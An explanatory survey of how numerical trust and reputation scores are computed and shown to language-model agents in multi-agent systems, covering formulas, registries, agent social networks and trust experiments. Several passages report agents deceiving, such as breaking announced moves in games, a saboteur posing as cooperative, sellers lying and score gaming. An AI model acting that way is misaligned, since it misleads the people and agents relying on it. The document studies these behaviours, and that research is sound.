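# Showing AI agents numerical trust scores about one another: cooperation, deference and manipulation

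## What a trust score is and why one agent would show it to another

A trust score is a numerical rating of how reliable or cooperative an agent can be expected to be. Multi-agent systems, in which several AI programs negotiate, trade or share work, have used such scores for decades, mostly in fixed formulas for choosing partners or weighting reports. A newer practice is to put the score in a large language model's prompt and let the model decide how to respond to it.

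In an invented example, Agent A plans deliveries for a bakery and Agent B plans them for a florist across the road. The bakery's van carried the florist's orders on Tuesday, and the florist's van is due to carry the bread on Thursday. On Wednesday evening, B writes that the northern bridge has closed, that the van will leave an hour early, and that B needs the customers' addresses and gate codes to plan the stops. A's prompt contains this message, the bakery's instructions, and the line "Agent B, trust 0.82".

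The line could change four decisions. A can cooperate by relying on B's van and leaving its own in the garage, or it can quietly book a second van. It can believe the news about the bridge or suspect an excuse. It can disclose the addresses, which the job requires, and perhaps also the gate codes, which the job may not require because the driver could ring the bell. And it can check the bridge on the road authority's page before doing any of this. If the line said 0.31 and every other word were the same, a careful person would probably decide some of these differently. It is hard to establish whether a language model would, because few experiments vary the number alone. The agents usually see it beside a history, a written verdict or an instruction on how to use it.

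### Trust, trustworthiness and reputation

A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model, a system trained to continue text. The program assembles a prompt from the goal, the rules and the recent messages, sends it to the model, and turns the reply into an action such as a vote, a payment or a message to another agent. The model itself usually keeps nothing between calls, so anything agent A needs to know about agent B has to be in the prompt.

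The reading agent, A, sees a score for the scored agent, B, and decides what to do. A's trust is its readiness to rely on B when B could let it down, while B's trustworthiness is how reliably B actually behaves. The score is somebody's estimate of B's trustworthiness, shown where it may influence A's trust. It can fail because it is inaccurate, as when B is perfectly reliable but has a low score, or because A reads 0.82 and ignores it.

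"Trust score" has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) pairs a "trustor" with a "trustee" (terms from research on human trust), lets them talk, and then asks the trustor a fixed set of questions. The trust score is high if the trustor is likely to give the trusting answer. That score measures the behavior of the agent doing the trusting, whereas the 0.82 in A's prompt is a claim about the agent to be trusted.

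Reputation is broader than either. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a set of collective beliefs or evaluations about individuals, based on their past behaviour. In the paper's system, RepuNet, twenty agents (GPT-4o mini in the main runs) rate themselves and one another. The system stores each reputation as a record with five fields: who the agent is, the scenario, the role it played there, a description in plain language, and a number from −1 to 1. The record includes the scenario and role because someone who is a good parent may be a poor colleague. The line in A's prompt has much less detail, so A cannot tell whether B earned its 0.82 by delivering on time or by paying promptly.

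Some designs explain what the scale means. The closest real match to the invented line is in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), which tested versions of Gemini-2.5-Flash, Grok-4.1-Fast, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini in repeated negotiations. Five parties bargain over five issues, a deal needs four of the five votes, and one party secretly wants no deal. Each agent's prompt gives a score between 0 and 1, to two decimals, for every counterpart. The prompt also explains that a party near 1 has voted in line with what it said and accommodated others in its proposals, while a party near 0 has done the opposite.

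### The prisoner's dilemma and the two kinds of reciprocity

Much of the work on scores and cooperation starts from a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting, although all would gain if all cooperated. In the standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives 3 points. If both defect, each receives 1. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator receives 0. Ren and colleagues use these payoffs, as does *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for social behaviour in language models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses smaller numbers with the same structure, so point totals from the different papers cannot be compared directly.

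A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players reason this way, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would each get by cooperating.

A trust score does not remove the incentive to defect. Suppose A reads 0.82 as the probability that B will cooperate. Cooperating then earns A 3 × 0.82 = 2.46 points on average, and defecting earns 5 × 0.82 + 1 × 0.18 = 4.28. For any probability *p*, the advantage of defecting is 1 + *p*, so a selfish player in a single, unobserved round gains more by betraying a trustworthy partner than an untrustworthy one. Good information about B gives A a selfish reason to cooperate only if something later depends on what A does now. Theorists have described two main ways this can happen.

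Under direct reciprocity, the later consequence comes from the same partner, because the two players meet repeatedly, remember what happened, and can respond in kind. Tit-for-tat, a very simple rule that cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move, did well in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. For cooperation to last, the players must not know which round is the last. Defecting in a known last round has no later consequence, so both players are tempted to defect there, which then gives them a reason to defect in the round before it, and so on. How likely another round must be to sustain cooperation depends on the payoffs. Suppose a partner cooperates until it is first betrayed and then always defects. With the payoffs above, a player who betrays it gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in every later round, so betrayal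 is worthwhile only if the chance of a further round is below one half. A doesn't need a score for any of this, because it can rely on its own memory of B.

Indirect reciprocity means helping those who have a record of helping others, rather than those who have helped you. If the florist's agent leaves the bread on the pavement and never deals with the bakery again, the butcher's agent may still hear about it and refuse to share a van. The reward for cooperating comes from third parties, provided that they can see enough of the record and that the agent will need partners again. So information has to get from whoever saw the act to whoever decides next, and a trust score is one way to carry it. In the tests of Jung and colleagues, the score is a running sum that goes up one for each cooperation and down one for each defection. Tewolde and colleagues use no number and instead show the player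 its partner's past interactions, along with those of the partner's earlier partners. With the sum, an agent that refuses to help a known cheat loses a point, exactly as if it had cheated a helper, whereas the longer record can let the player distinguish the two cases. Tewolde and colleagues find no consensus in the literature on whether the record should include such context.

### Four questions that every design answers

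Two systems can put the same line about a trust score in a prompt and still differ in who produces the score, whom it is about, who can see it, and what happens as a result.

An agent can produce the trust scores it reads. In Sarker and colleagues' negotiation games, each agent updates its own scores of the others after reviewing a game's public transcript. The transcripts do not carry over to the next game, so the agent retains only the scores. Peers can also supply the information behind a score, as in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), where agents publish evaluations of one another's actions as gossip. In the simulated marketplace of *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the platform calculates each seller's reputation from customer complaints. Experimenters can also set the score themselves. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*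 (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) fixes it at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 for agents running on DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT and Llama-3-8B. A score set by hand is easier to control because it does not depend on an agent's conduct, but this leaves open whether agents would treat an earned score the same way.

Most scores are about another agent, but RepuNet's agents also keep one about themselves, a guess at how others see them. A score can also cover something narrower than a whole agent. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents running on gpt-5-mini can receive a summary of how truthful each neighbour has been. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) scores individual messages for qualities such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. This distinction would matter to the bakery because B may be honest and still be wrong about the bridge, and a score for B's character would not help A notice the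 error.

Designs differ most in visibility. An exposed score is one that an agent can read. A score that a platform uses only internally, for instance to order search results, can change which agents meet, but agents cannot use it in their reasoning. Sarker and colleagues expose each score only to the agent that holds it, though every agent learns from its prompt that the other parties keep scores on it in the same way. Yang and colleagues show the scored agent its own rating out of five stars, so a seller can see its standing fall. Jung and colleagues vary visibility directly, with five open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. In their reputation trials, the prompt might include "Opponent Public Score: +3" above a short list of the opponent's recent moves. In half of the trials the agent also learns that its own choice will go on a public record for future opponents to see, and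 in the other half that its choice is anonymous. The information about the opponent tests how an agent reads a score, and the information about the agent's own choice tests how it behaves when it is about to receive one. The opponent's score and list of moves always agree, so a change in behaviour could come from either.

Some systems let agents decide how to act on a trust score, while others fix the consequences by rule. Sarker and colleagues run one condition in which agents get only their scores and an explanation of the scale, and another in which the prompt also advises them to doubt the motive behind a tolerable deal if a low-scoring party offers it, and not to make concessions for a vote that will never come. In RepuNet, an agent consults its view of a peer and decides whether to keep or cut the connection. In the marketplace of Yang and colleagues, by contrast, a lower reputation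 brings fewer sales by construction. *Agoran* (2025), a design for an automated market in mobile-network services, turns its trust verdict into a warning, a fine or a credit and announces it to all participants. Such rules take effect whether or not any agent understands the score, but where a language model decides how to respond, the consequence depends on what the model takes a score such as 0.82 to mean.

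The experiment by Xu and colleagues falls between these two arrangements. They treat the score as the internal state of an agent that guards sensitive data, and it affects both how strictly the agent guards the data and how much detail its answers contain. A change in disclosure in their experiment therefore reflects the whole setup, not just the number.

### Why designers expose scores, and why others object

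The main argument for showing agents trust scores is that agents increasingly deal with others they have never met. Ren and colleagues hold that reputation lets agents cooperate without a shared past, and that it is a lightweight, scalable substitute for monitoring everyone or formally enforcing rules. Reputation also lets agents avoid free-riders, and gives an agent that knows it has a reputation a reason to protect it. Sarker and colleagues argue from negotiation, where an obstructive party can present sabotage as principle. A human negotiator would remember who had blocked what last time and give their objections less weight, and an explicit score is meant to let a language-model agent do the same.

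A second argument is that reputation can give agents a motive to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues point out that training or instructing agents to be cooperative relies on every user and model provider to do it. They prefer mechanisms, such as reputation, that would make cooperation sensible even for an agent that cares only about its own payoff. Similarly, Yang and colleagues consider an instruction to be truthful too brittle for sellers under competitive pressure, and want sellers to see that lying loses them sales.

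The first objection to trust scores is that they can be wrong. The platform in Yang and colleagues' paper never learns whether a product is really waterproof. It sees complaints, but some come from satisfied customers who complain by mistake, so a simple penalty for each complaint also takes sales from honest sellers. Yang and colleagues improve the penalty rather than abandon the score. But any score is only as good as what its producer can observe, and reporting it to two decimal places doesn't show how little that may have been.

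Others worry that an agent may defer to a highly rated peer, adopting its answer or granting its request because of who it is and not because of its reasons. Xu and colleagues are concerned with over-disclosure, in which an agent hands over more sensitive information than the task requires. In their example, a project manager's agent asks for personnel costs to plan a budget. The total payroll would be enough, but the agent holding the records is too trusting and adds names, salaries and home addresses. They say trust has a strength, a scope (which information and actions it covers) and a degree of revocability, and that a system should state all three so that somebody can audit them. "Trust 0.82" gives only the strength, so A could mistake a good record with vans for a reason to send gate codes.

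High scores can also weaken the checks that produced them. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers in their market examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so the same lie draws fewer complaints, while the seller's standing brings it more customers to mislead.

The last objection is that agents may pursue the number for its own sake. Score gaming means raising or drawing on one's score in ways that don't reflect better conduct, and an agent can try it without seeing its score. The saboteur in the games of Sarker and colleagues never learns what the others think of it. But it reads in its prompt that a party known for constant blocking loses influence, and that siding with the majority when its vote can't change the result makes a party look cooperative without giving anything up.

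## How trust scores are computed and displayed

Most trust scores begin as a running tally of how often an agent's dealings with others went well or badly. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses such a tally in a simulated online market where GPT-4o plays every buyer and seller. Only the seller knows a product's real quality before the sale. Afterwards, the buyer gives a thumbs-up if the product was at least as good as advertised and a thumbs-down if it was worse. The market shows each seller's thumbs-up and thumbs-down totals to all buyers and sellers.

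A designer can combine good and bad ratings into one number by subtracting the bad from the good, as Jung and colleagues do with cooperations and defections. But a seller with 8 good ratings and 2 bad ones gets the same score, +6, as a seller with 53 good and 47 bad. Showing the share of ratings that are good would separate these sellers, at 0.80 and 0.53. However, a seller whose only rating is good would score a perfect 1.00, and a newcomer would have no score, because the share would require dividing by zero.

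### The beta formula

Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed a standard remedy in 2002, the beta reputation formula:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

In effect, every agent starts with one imaginary good rating and one imaginary bad one. A newcomer therefore scores 0.5, and one good rating raises that only to 0.67.

The extra ratings come from probability theory. Suppose agent B behaves well with an unknown fixed probability *p*, and each rating is an independent observation of B's behaviour. Suppose also that, before any ratings arrive, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *g* good and *b* bad ratings, Bayes' rule gives *p* a probability density proportional to *p*^*g* × (1 − *p*)^*b*. This is a beta distribution, and its average is the formula above. If these assumptions hold, the score is the probability that the next interaction with B will go well.

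The width of the curve measures how uncertain the estimate is. For a score *s* based on *n* ratings, the standard deviation is the square root of *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* + 3).

| Ratings | Good minus bad | Share good | Beta score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | undefined | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 1 good | +1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 8 good, 2 bad | +6 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 80 good, 20 bad | +60 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.04 |

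The scores in the last two rows are close, but one is much more certain than the other. With 8 good ratings and 2 bad ones, there is about a 12% chance that B behaves well less than 60% of the time. With 80 good and 20 bad, the chance is below one in ten thousand. An agent that sees only "trust 0.75" or "trust 0.79" cannot tell how many ratings the score is based on, which could matter a good deal if it is about to hand over gate codes.

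A system can easily fix this by printing the number of ratings beside the score. It can also print a more cautious score, such as the average minus one standard deviation, which would be 0.63 for the short record and 0.75 for the long one. This score accounts for uncertainty, but a reader can no longer tell a mediocre agent from a good one with a short history.

### Discounting old ratings

The beta formula assumes that B's behaviour never changes. If B receives 80 good ratings and then 20 bad ones, its score is 0.79, the same as if the bad ratings had been scattered among the good ones.

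Discounting gives old ratings less weight. A common method multiplies both totals by a factor such as 0.9 before adding each new rating. The 80 good ratings then have a combined weight of almost 10 when the bad ratings begin. After 20 bad ratings, the good ratings weigh about 1.2 and the bad ones about 8.8. The score is 0.18, which is a much better guide to B's next delivery.

Discounting older ratings limits how much evidence a score can reflect. With a factor of 0.9, the weights can never add up to more than 10, so a thousand ratings count for no more than ten undiscounted ones, and even an agent with a perfect record cannot score above 0.92. A factor closer to 1 allows more certainty but makes the score respond more slowly when an agent starts behaving badly.

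Another method is to drop everything outside a recent window. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) combines the two methods, though its agents learn by trial and error from rewards and are not language models. When one agent sees another do something helpful or harmful, it records +1 or −1 and updates its opinion to a weighted average of that value and its earlier opinion. If the earlier opinion has a weight of 0.9, one harmful act lowers an opinion of 0.8 to 0.62. The system then averages the population's opinions of that agent, and the agent's reputation is the mean of the most recent of these averages.

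Designers must also decide whether a score should change when no new ratings arrive. In Wu's system, an opinion stays the same until there is new evidence. If the rating totals instead shrink each week, an idle agent's score drifts back towards 0.5. This drift is arguably reasonable for language-model agents, because an operator can replace the model behind an agent while its name and ratings stay the same.

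In the market of Lei and colleagues, each rating becomes visible only after a fixed number of rounds, so the newest ratings have no weight. All sellers therefore start without a visible record, and a seller whose quality drops keeps its old totals for a while.

### Adding other measurements

A trust score can use more than ratings. *Contextual Trust Evaluation for Robust Coordination in Large Language Model Multi-Agent Systems* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, computes a score for GPT-4 agents that work on shared tasks. Recent task success makes up 40% of the score. Communication makes up 35% and is measured as the share of interactions that succeeded, reduced by the proportion of redundant messages. Consistency makes up the other 25% and is 1 minus the standard deviation of the agent's recent results.

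A composite like this uses more information than a tally, but the weights are a matter of judgment and can have odd effects. An agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent, so if it also communicates well, it scores 0 for success, 0.35 for communication and 0.25 for consistency, a total of 0.60. An equally good communicator that succeeds at five tasks out of ten loses about half of its consistency points and ends up at about 0.67. That gap of 0.07 is badly misleading for an agent deciding whether to rely on one of these two, and the total doesn't show where the points came from.

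### Weighting ratings by who gave them

The scores described so far count every rating equally, whether it comes from a long-standing customer or a new account. Transitive trust is the idea that if A trusts B and B trusts C, A has some reason to trust C. The best-known way to compute it is EigenTrust, an algorithm that Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, where some users passed off corrupt files as good ones.

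Each agent first looks at its own dealings. For every partner it subtracts bad experiences from good ones and replaces any negative result with zero. It then divides by the total, so that the trust it gives to all its partners adds up to 1. Write *c*(*i*,*j*) for the share of agent *i*'s trust that goes to agent *j*. The overall score *t* of agent *j* is

*t*(*j*) = Σ *c*(*i*,*j*) × *t*(*i*), summed over all agents *i*.

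An agent's score is the sum of the shares of trust that other agents give it, each multiplied by the giver's own score. This definition is circular because each score depends on other scores. The usual solution is to start all agents with equal scores and apply the rule repeatedly until the scores stop changing.

In a three-way example, the bakery splits its trust equally between the florist and the butcher, the florist gives all of its trust to the bakery, and the butcher splits its trust equally between the bakery and the florist. All three start with a score of 0.33. After one round the bakery has 0.50, the florist 0.33 and the butcher 0.17. The scores settle at 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22, so the bakery's opinion has twice the influence of the butcher's.

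A ring of fake agents that praise only one another gets no trust from outside the ring, but under the basic rule it would keep whatever trust it started with. EigenTrust therefore gives a fixed fraction of all trust in each round to a few agents that the operator chose in advance. The ring loses that fraction of its trust every round, so its score falls toward zero. This protection depends on how well the operator chose those agents.

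EigenTrust scores can mislead a language model that reads them. They are shares of a fixed total, so in a network of a thousand agents the average score is 0.001. A model that sees "trust 0.001" in its prompt could easily mistake an ordinary agent for a dishonest one. EigenTrust also replaces negative results with zero, which erases the difference between an agent that cheated and one that nobody has met. Finally, the method assumes that agents who behave well also judge others well, but a florist that delivers on time may still be bad at assessing butchers.

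Wu's agents share opinions in a simpler way, with each agent taking an equally weighted average of the opinions of all agents within a certain distance. A distance of zero keeps every opinion private, and an unlimited distance produces something like the public ratings of an online marketplace. At distances in between, an agent can have a bad reputation in one neighbourhood and a good one in the next.

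### Scores that agents write themselves

A language model can also produce the score directly. In Ren and colleagues' RepuNet system, a model rewrites both the score and the written assessment in an agent's record of a peer whenever new information arrives.

After two agents meet, the model running one of them receives the memory of the encounter, any previous record of the other agent, and instructions to consider trustworthiness, willingness to help, and competence. It writes a short verdict, such as "James is too self-centered, often prioritizing his interests over the community's needs", and assigns matching weights that sum to 1 across five levels, from very bad to very good. The agent then updates its view of its own reputation in a similar way and decides whether to stay connected to the other agent.

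Next the agent decides whether to gossip about the encounter, and to whom. The listener summarizes the gossip and rates its credibility on a five-point scale, considering the gossiper's reputation and how much of the gossip it heard earlier was not credible. Then the listener rewrites its own record of the agent being discussed and, if it has dealt with that agent before, reconsiders their connection. This is transitive trust without a formula, since a listener is supposed to discount what it hears from a disreputable source.

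The distribution over five levels could express uncertainty, much like the beta curve, but reducing it to a single number loses that information. Suppose the levels are worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. An agent gets 0 if the model assigns all the probability to neutral. Another agent also gets 0 if the model splits the probability equally between very good and very bad, even though lending a van to that agent would be riskier.

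Unlike a fixed formula, a model can take circumstances into account. If B's van came late because the northern bridge had closed, a tally would still record a bad delivery, but a model can read the explanation and excuse the delay. A model can also treat a forgotten receipt and a stolen van as different offences without anyone having listed them in advance. The next reader can also see from the text accompanying the score why it is low.

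A designer who lets a model judge reputation gives up predictability. Under the beta formula, one more bad rating lowers the score for a record of 8 good and 2 bad ratings from 0.75 to 0.69, and anyone can check the calculation. A model might respond to the same event with a small correction or a complete reversal, and two models might respond differently. RepuNet always uses the most recent record as the agent's reputation, so a misjudgment can carry over into the next update, and there are no running totals to correct it from. If two agents pass on gossip about the same quarrel, the listener may count it twice. Because a model reads the evidence as text, a well-written excuse may also improve an agent's reputation as much as keeping a promise would.

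Gossip may also push these scores upward. Ren and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier on the gossip in a scenario where agents discuss whether to join an energy-saving program, and found about 90% of it positive. Agents mentioned more often in gossip tended to have higher reputations. This does not prove that gossip inflated anyone's score, because popular agents may attract more gossip. But scores based mainly on praise will make bad agents hard to identify. RepuNet's agents still cooperated far more than agents without it, so the scores must have been of some use.

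### Where the number appears

The simplest display is a line in the prompt, but the text around it varies. Sarker and colleagues explain the scale, and Jung and colleagues list recent moves in their tests. When a RepuNet agent decides whether to keep a connection after a meeting, its prompt contains the other agent's reputation, the memory of the encounter and a description of the deciding agent's own character, so it may cut the connection for reasons unrelated to the reputation number.

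An agent may also see its own score. Sellers in the market of Lei and colleagues see their own thumbs-up and thumbs-down totals, and they plan each round using a memory that includes the history of these totals. A seller can therefore connect a drop in its standing with what it did in earlier rounds. In RepuNet, an agent only estimates its own reputation, so one with a flattering view of itself could keep rating itself highly while its peers cut ties with it.

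Agents can also pass scores on in conversation. The butcher's agent might write to the bakery's, "I'd put the florist at about 0.9." The bakery's agent then has a number with no supporting record, on a scale that only the butcher's agent knows, from a party that may want the florist to look good. It would have to judge how far to trust the butcher's agent before it could use the number. RepuNet's listeners make such a judgment, but they store a verbal summary of the conversation, for instance that someone has lost the speaker's trust through inconsistent performance.

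Finally, a program can use the score to route work without a model interpreting it. In Gao and colleagues' system, the coordinator multiplies each agent's trust score by its capability for a role and by the importance of that role to the task, then looks for the assignment with the highest total. Only agents with a trust score of at least 0.70 may lead. The full system completed 87.4% of its tasks, compared with 62.3% for a version without trust scores and 71.5% for one with fixed roles. It also had a shared memory that reduced repeated messages, so the improvement can't be attributed to the trust scores alone.

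Agents can also see the scores in that shared memory, because every agent can read the entries and each one includes the acting agent's trust score at the time. If an agent relied more on entries from high-scoring agents, the scores would affect its reasoning as well as its role. Designers who want a score to affect only routing have to keep it out of everything the agents read, including logs.

### A public registry: ERC-8004

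The systems described so far are all experiments in which one team controls the agents and the scores. Agents that belong to different companies need a shared place to look up agents they don't know. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for doing this on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger maintained jointly by many computers). It specifies three registries, which record agents' identities, feedback about them, and independent checks on their work.

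The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) made the rating an optional entry in a file outside the blockchain and left all scoring to other services. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, requires a score from 0 to 100 for every piece of feedback. Under this draft, a query about an agent returns the number of ratings and their average, so a reader can at least tell whether an average of 80 comes from ten ratings or a thousand.

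The version that went live on 29 January 2026 has a looser format. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it in a study of three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May 2026. Feedback now consists of a positive or negative number, a count of decimal places, and two free-form labels that indicate what the number measures. The people who control an agent cannot rate it from their own accounts. A rater can withdraw a rating, but the registry marks it as withdrawn instead of deleting it. Anyone can attach a reply to a rating.

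With free-form labels, the same field can contain almost anything. In examples from SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, a third-party manual, an uptime of 99.77% becomes the value 9977 with two decimal places, while a response time of 560 milliseconds and revenues of $560 both become 560 with none. Lower is better for response time but not for revenues, so an agent that reads the value without its label could rank a slow service above a fast one. The guide also suggests converting star ratings at 20 points per star, which means the worst possible review still contributes 20 out of 100.

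Xiong and colleagues conclude that the feedback registry cannot work as a trust signal in its current form, partly because its values are not comparable and a single entry can move an agent's overall score. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for safer payments between agents, reports from their data that if 90 is the threshold for trusting an agent, one maximum rating lifts the median rated agent above it on all three blockchains. An average can move that far only if an agent has very few ratings or is already close to the threshold. The beta formula would reduce the effect, since one perfect rating takes a newcomer to 0.67 rather than 1.00. It would help less against someone who can produce fake ratings in bulk, which Xiong and colleagues found to be cheap.

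The records also contain little else that a reader could check. More than 98% of them include neither a claimed proof of payment nor a link to a task, so a reader usually can't tell whether the rater ever used the service. The registry for independent checks, which could have supplied stronger evidence, had no confirmed deployment during the period Xiong and colleagues studied. They also found little feedback, counting somewhat more than 150,000 ratings for more than 170,000 registered agents, most of which are placeholders. On each blockchain, at most 15% of the agents have a valid registration file that lists a way to contact them.

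An agent does not see any of this unless its software queries the registry. Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the manual of a software library for the registry, describes a query that returns a summary value and the number of ratings behind it. Whoever makes the query must supply a list of raters, because fake raters could flood an unfiltered summary. So the bakery has to decide whose ratings it accepts before it can learn the florist's score, and the butcher, with a different list, may get a different score. EigenTrust solves the same problem with its pre-chosen agents, but here each reader has to choose its own raters.

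### Karma on Moltbook

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, agents post, comment and vote as people do on Reddit, and each has a karma score. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes a homepage leaderboard based on karma. The homepage also invites people to observe, so they are at least part of the audience for these scores.

Karma can only be as informative as the votes behind it, and the agents rarely vote. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 6.7 million comments over 40 days and found that 97.3% had no upvotes and only 1,084 had a downvote. Karma was also highly concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.935, where 0 means that all agents have the same amount and 1 means that a single agent has everything. For most agents, a low score probably reflects few votes, like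 a newcomer's 0.5 in the beta formula, rather than a bad record, but a reader who sees only a small number may well mistake it for a bad record.

The votes also depend on how the platform words its instructions. A typical Moltbook agent downloads a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and works through it. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived versions of the site's instruction files and found that the agents ignored the advice to upvote good posts until it became an explicit step in the checklist. Karma could therefore rise because the instructions changed, even if the agents' writing did not improve.

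*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between an agent's karma and its number of followers, and concludes that agents prefer to follow those with a good record. But the same correlation would appear if followers gave the upvotes, or if some agents were more visible and so gained more upvotes and followers. Karma could guide the choice of whom to follow only if the number were in the text that an agent's software fetches before the agent decides. Displaying karma on a homepage leaderboard does not add it to that text.

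## Whether an agent's stated trust matches its behaviour

When agents rate one another, as they do in RepuNet, other agents may later read the ratings as trust scores. A rating should therefore reflect how the rated agent behaves, and the agent that gave it should act consistently with it. Suppose a butcher's agent rates a florist's agent at 0.9 but books a backup van every time the florist's agent promises one. The rating is then a poor guide to how much the butcher's agent trusts the florist's agent, and a bakery's agent should hesitate to rely on it.

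Some evidence suggests that ratings follow conduct. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran groups of five agents through ten rounds of six different games, using GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, and then acted, with no penalty for breaking its word. It then saw what everyone had announced, done and earned, and gave each of the others a trust score from 1 to 5 with a short written assessment. These scores and assessments went into its own prompt for the next round.

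One of the games is the diner's dilemma, in which a group splits a restaurant bill equally. Each diner gains by ordering the expensive dish, but all would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one. In groups of only Claude agents, every agent acted against its announcement in the first round, but at most 28% did so in any later round, and the average trust score rose from 1.00 to 2.92. GPT agents acted against at least 90% of their announcements throughout, and their trust scores for one another stayed close to 1.

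Shi and colleagues conclude that the scores move in the right direction but are not always well calibrated. It is also unclear whether a low score means that an agent is dishonest or uncooperative. Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements in the same game, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, which was good for the group. A score of 1 would accurately reflect their honesty but badly understate their cooperativeness. Because the agents see the written assessments along with the scores, we can't tell from their later choices whether they act on the number.

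### The trust game

To learn whether agents act on the trust they state, experimenters need a measure of behaviour. A common one is the trust game, or investment game, which the economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995. In the usual version for language models, a trustor has $10 and can send any amount *x* to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount, and the trustee returns a share *r* of what it received. The trustor ends up with

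10 − *x* + 3*rx* = 10 + (3*r* − 1)*x*.

The trustor therefore profits from sending money only if the trustee returns more than a third of what it receives. The amount sent measures trust because the trustor can lose it.

However, a trustor may also send money out of generosity. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared the trust game with a version in which the trustee can't return anything. GPT-4 sent $6.90 on average in the trust game and $6.30 in the other version, so hope of repayment explains only about 60 cents of what it sent. In an earlier study, people sent $6.00 and $3.60 respectively.

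Xie and colleagues also told the trustor either that it needed to trust the other player or that it must not. Only a few models, including GPT-4, followed both instructions. Most sent less when told to distrust, but many did not send more when told to trust. The models tested, which also included GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna, are long out of date. Still, their uneven response is a reason not to assume that a model will act on a line such as "trust 0.82", which is a much less direct instruction.

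### Questionnaires, investments and persuasion

*Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* compares what models say about trust with what they do. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025, with the same model always playing both trustor and trustee. The trustor never saw a trust score or a record of the trustee's conduct. Instead, the researchers tried to build trust in 24 ways:

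- In eight variants, the trustee made three turns of small talk, for example by asking questions, joking or offering compliments.
- In six, the trustor saw a prewritten conversation in which the two were, for instance, gaming partners or planning a podcast together.
- In five, the trustor's system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation) described the trustee, for instance as a long-time collaborator. Another five combined these prompts with small talk.

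The researchers then measured trust by questionnaire, investment and persuasion. The questionnaire has 18 questions, which psychologists developed for people in close relationships, and covers dependability, faith (confidence that the other will stand by you in future) and predictability. The investment measure has 12 questions about sharing or investing money, each asked with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. For persuasion, the trustee argued against the trustor's default answer, and the researchers recorded whether the trustor switched. They used 434 contentious yes-or-no questions and 1,225 comparisons between politicians. For a given question, they gave each model the same argument in all variants, so a better argument can't explain a difference in switching.

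After small talk, DeepSeek's questionnaire answers barely changed and it invested less when the stakes were high, but it became much easier to persuade. The increase in persuadability matters most if the trustee is malicious, and the questionnaire alone would not have shown it.

For each measure, the researchers then ranked the 24 variants by how much they raised it, averaged over the three models, and calculated the correlations between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

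| Questionnaire scale | Investment, $10 | Investment, $1,000 | Investment, $100,000 | Persuasion, yes-or-no questions | Persuasion, politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependability | −0.05 | −0.27 | −0.04 | −0.17 | −0.28 |
| Faith | −0.12 | −0.54 | −0.06 | 0.13 | −0.14 |
| Predictability | −0.14 | −0.42 | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.34 |

Fourteen of the fifteen correlations were negative, and the strongest was −0.54, between faith and investments of up to $1,000. The two kinds of behaviour, investment and persuasion, were also negatively correlated with each other, from −0.26 to −0.04. By contrast, the two persuasion tests had a correlation of 0.88, and the three questionnaire scales had correlations of 0.34 to 0.64 with one another.

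These results are good evidence that a model's stated trust is a poor guide to its behaviour, but weak evidence that the two move in opposite directions. With only 24 variants, a correlation must be at least about 0.4 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. Only two correlations in the table are that large, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for fifteen comparisons.

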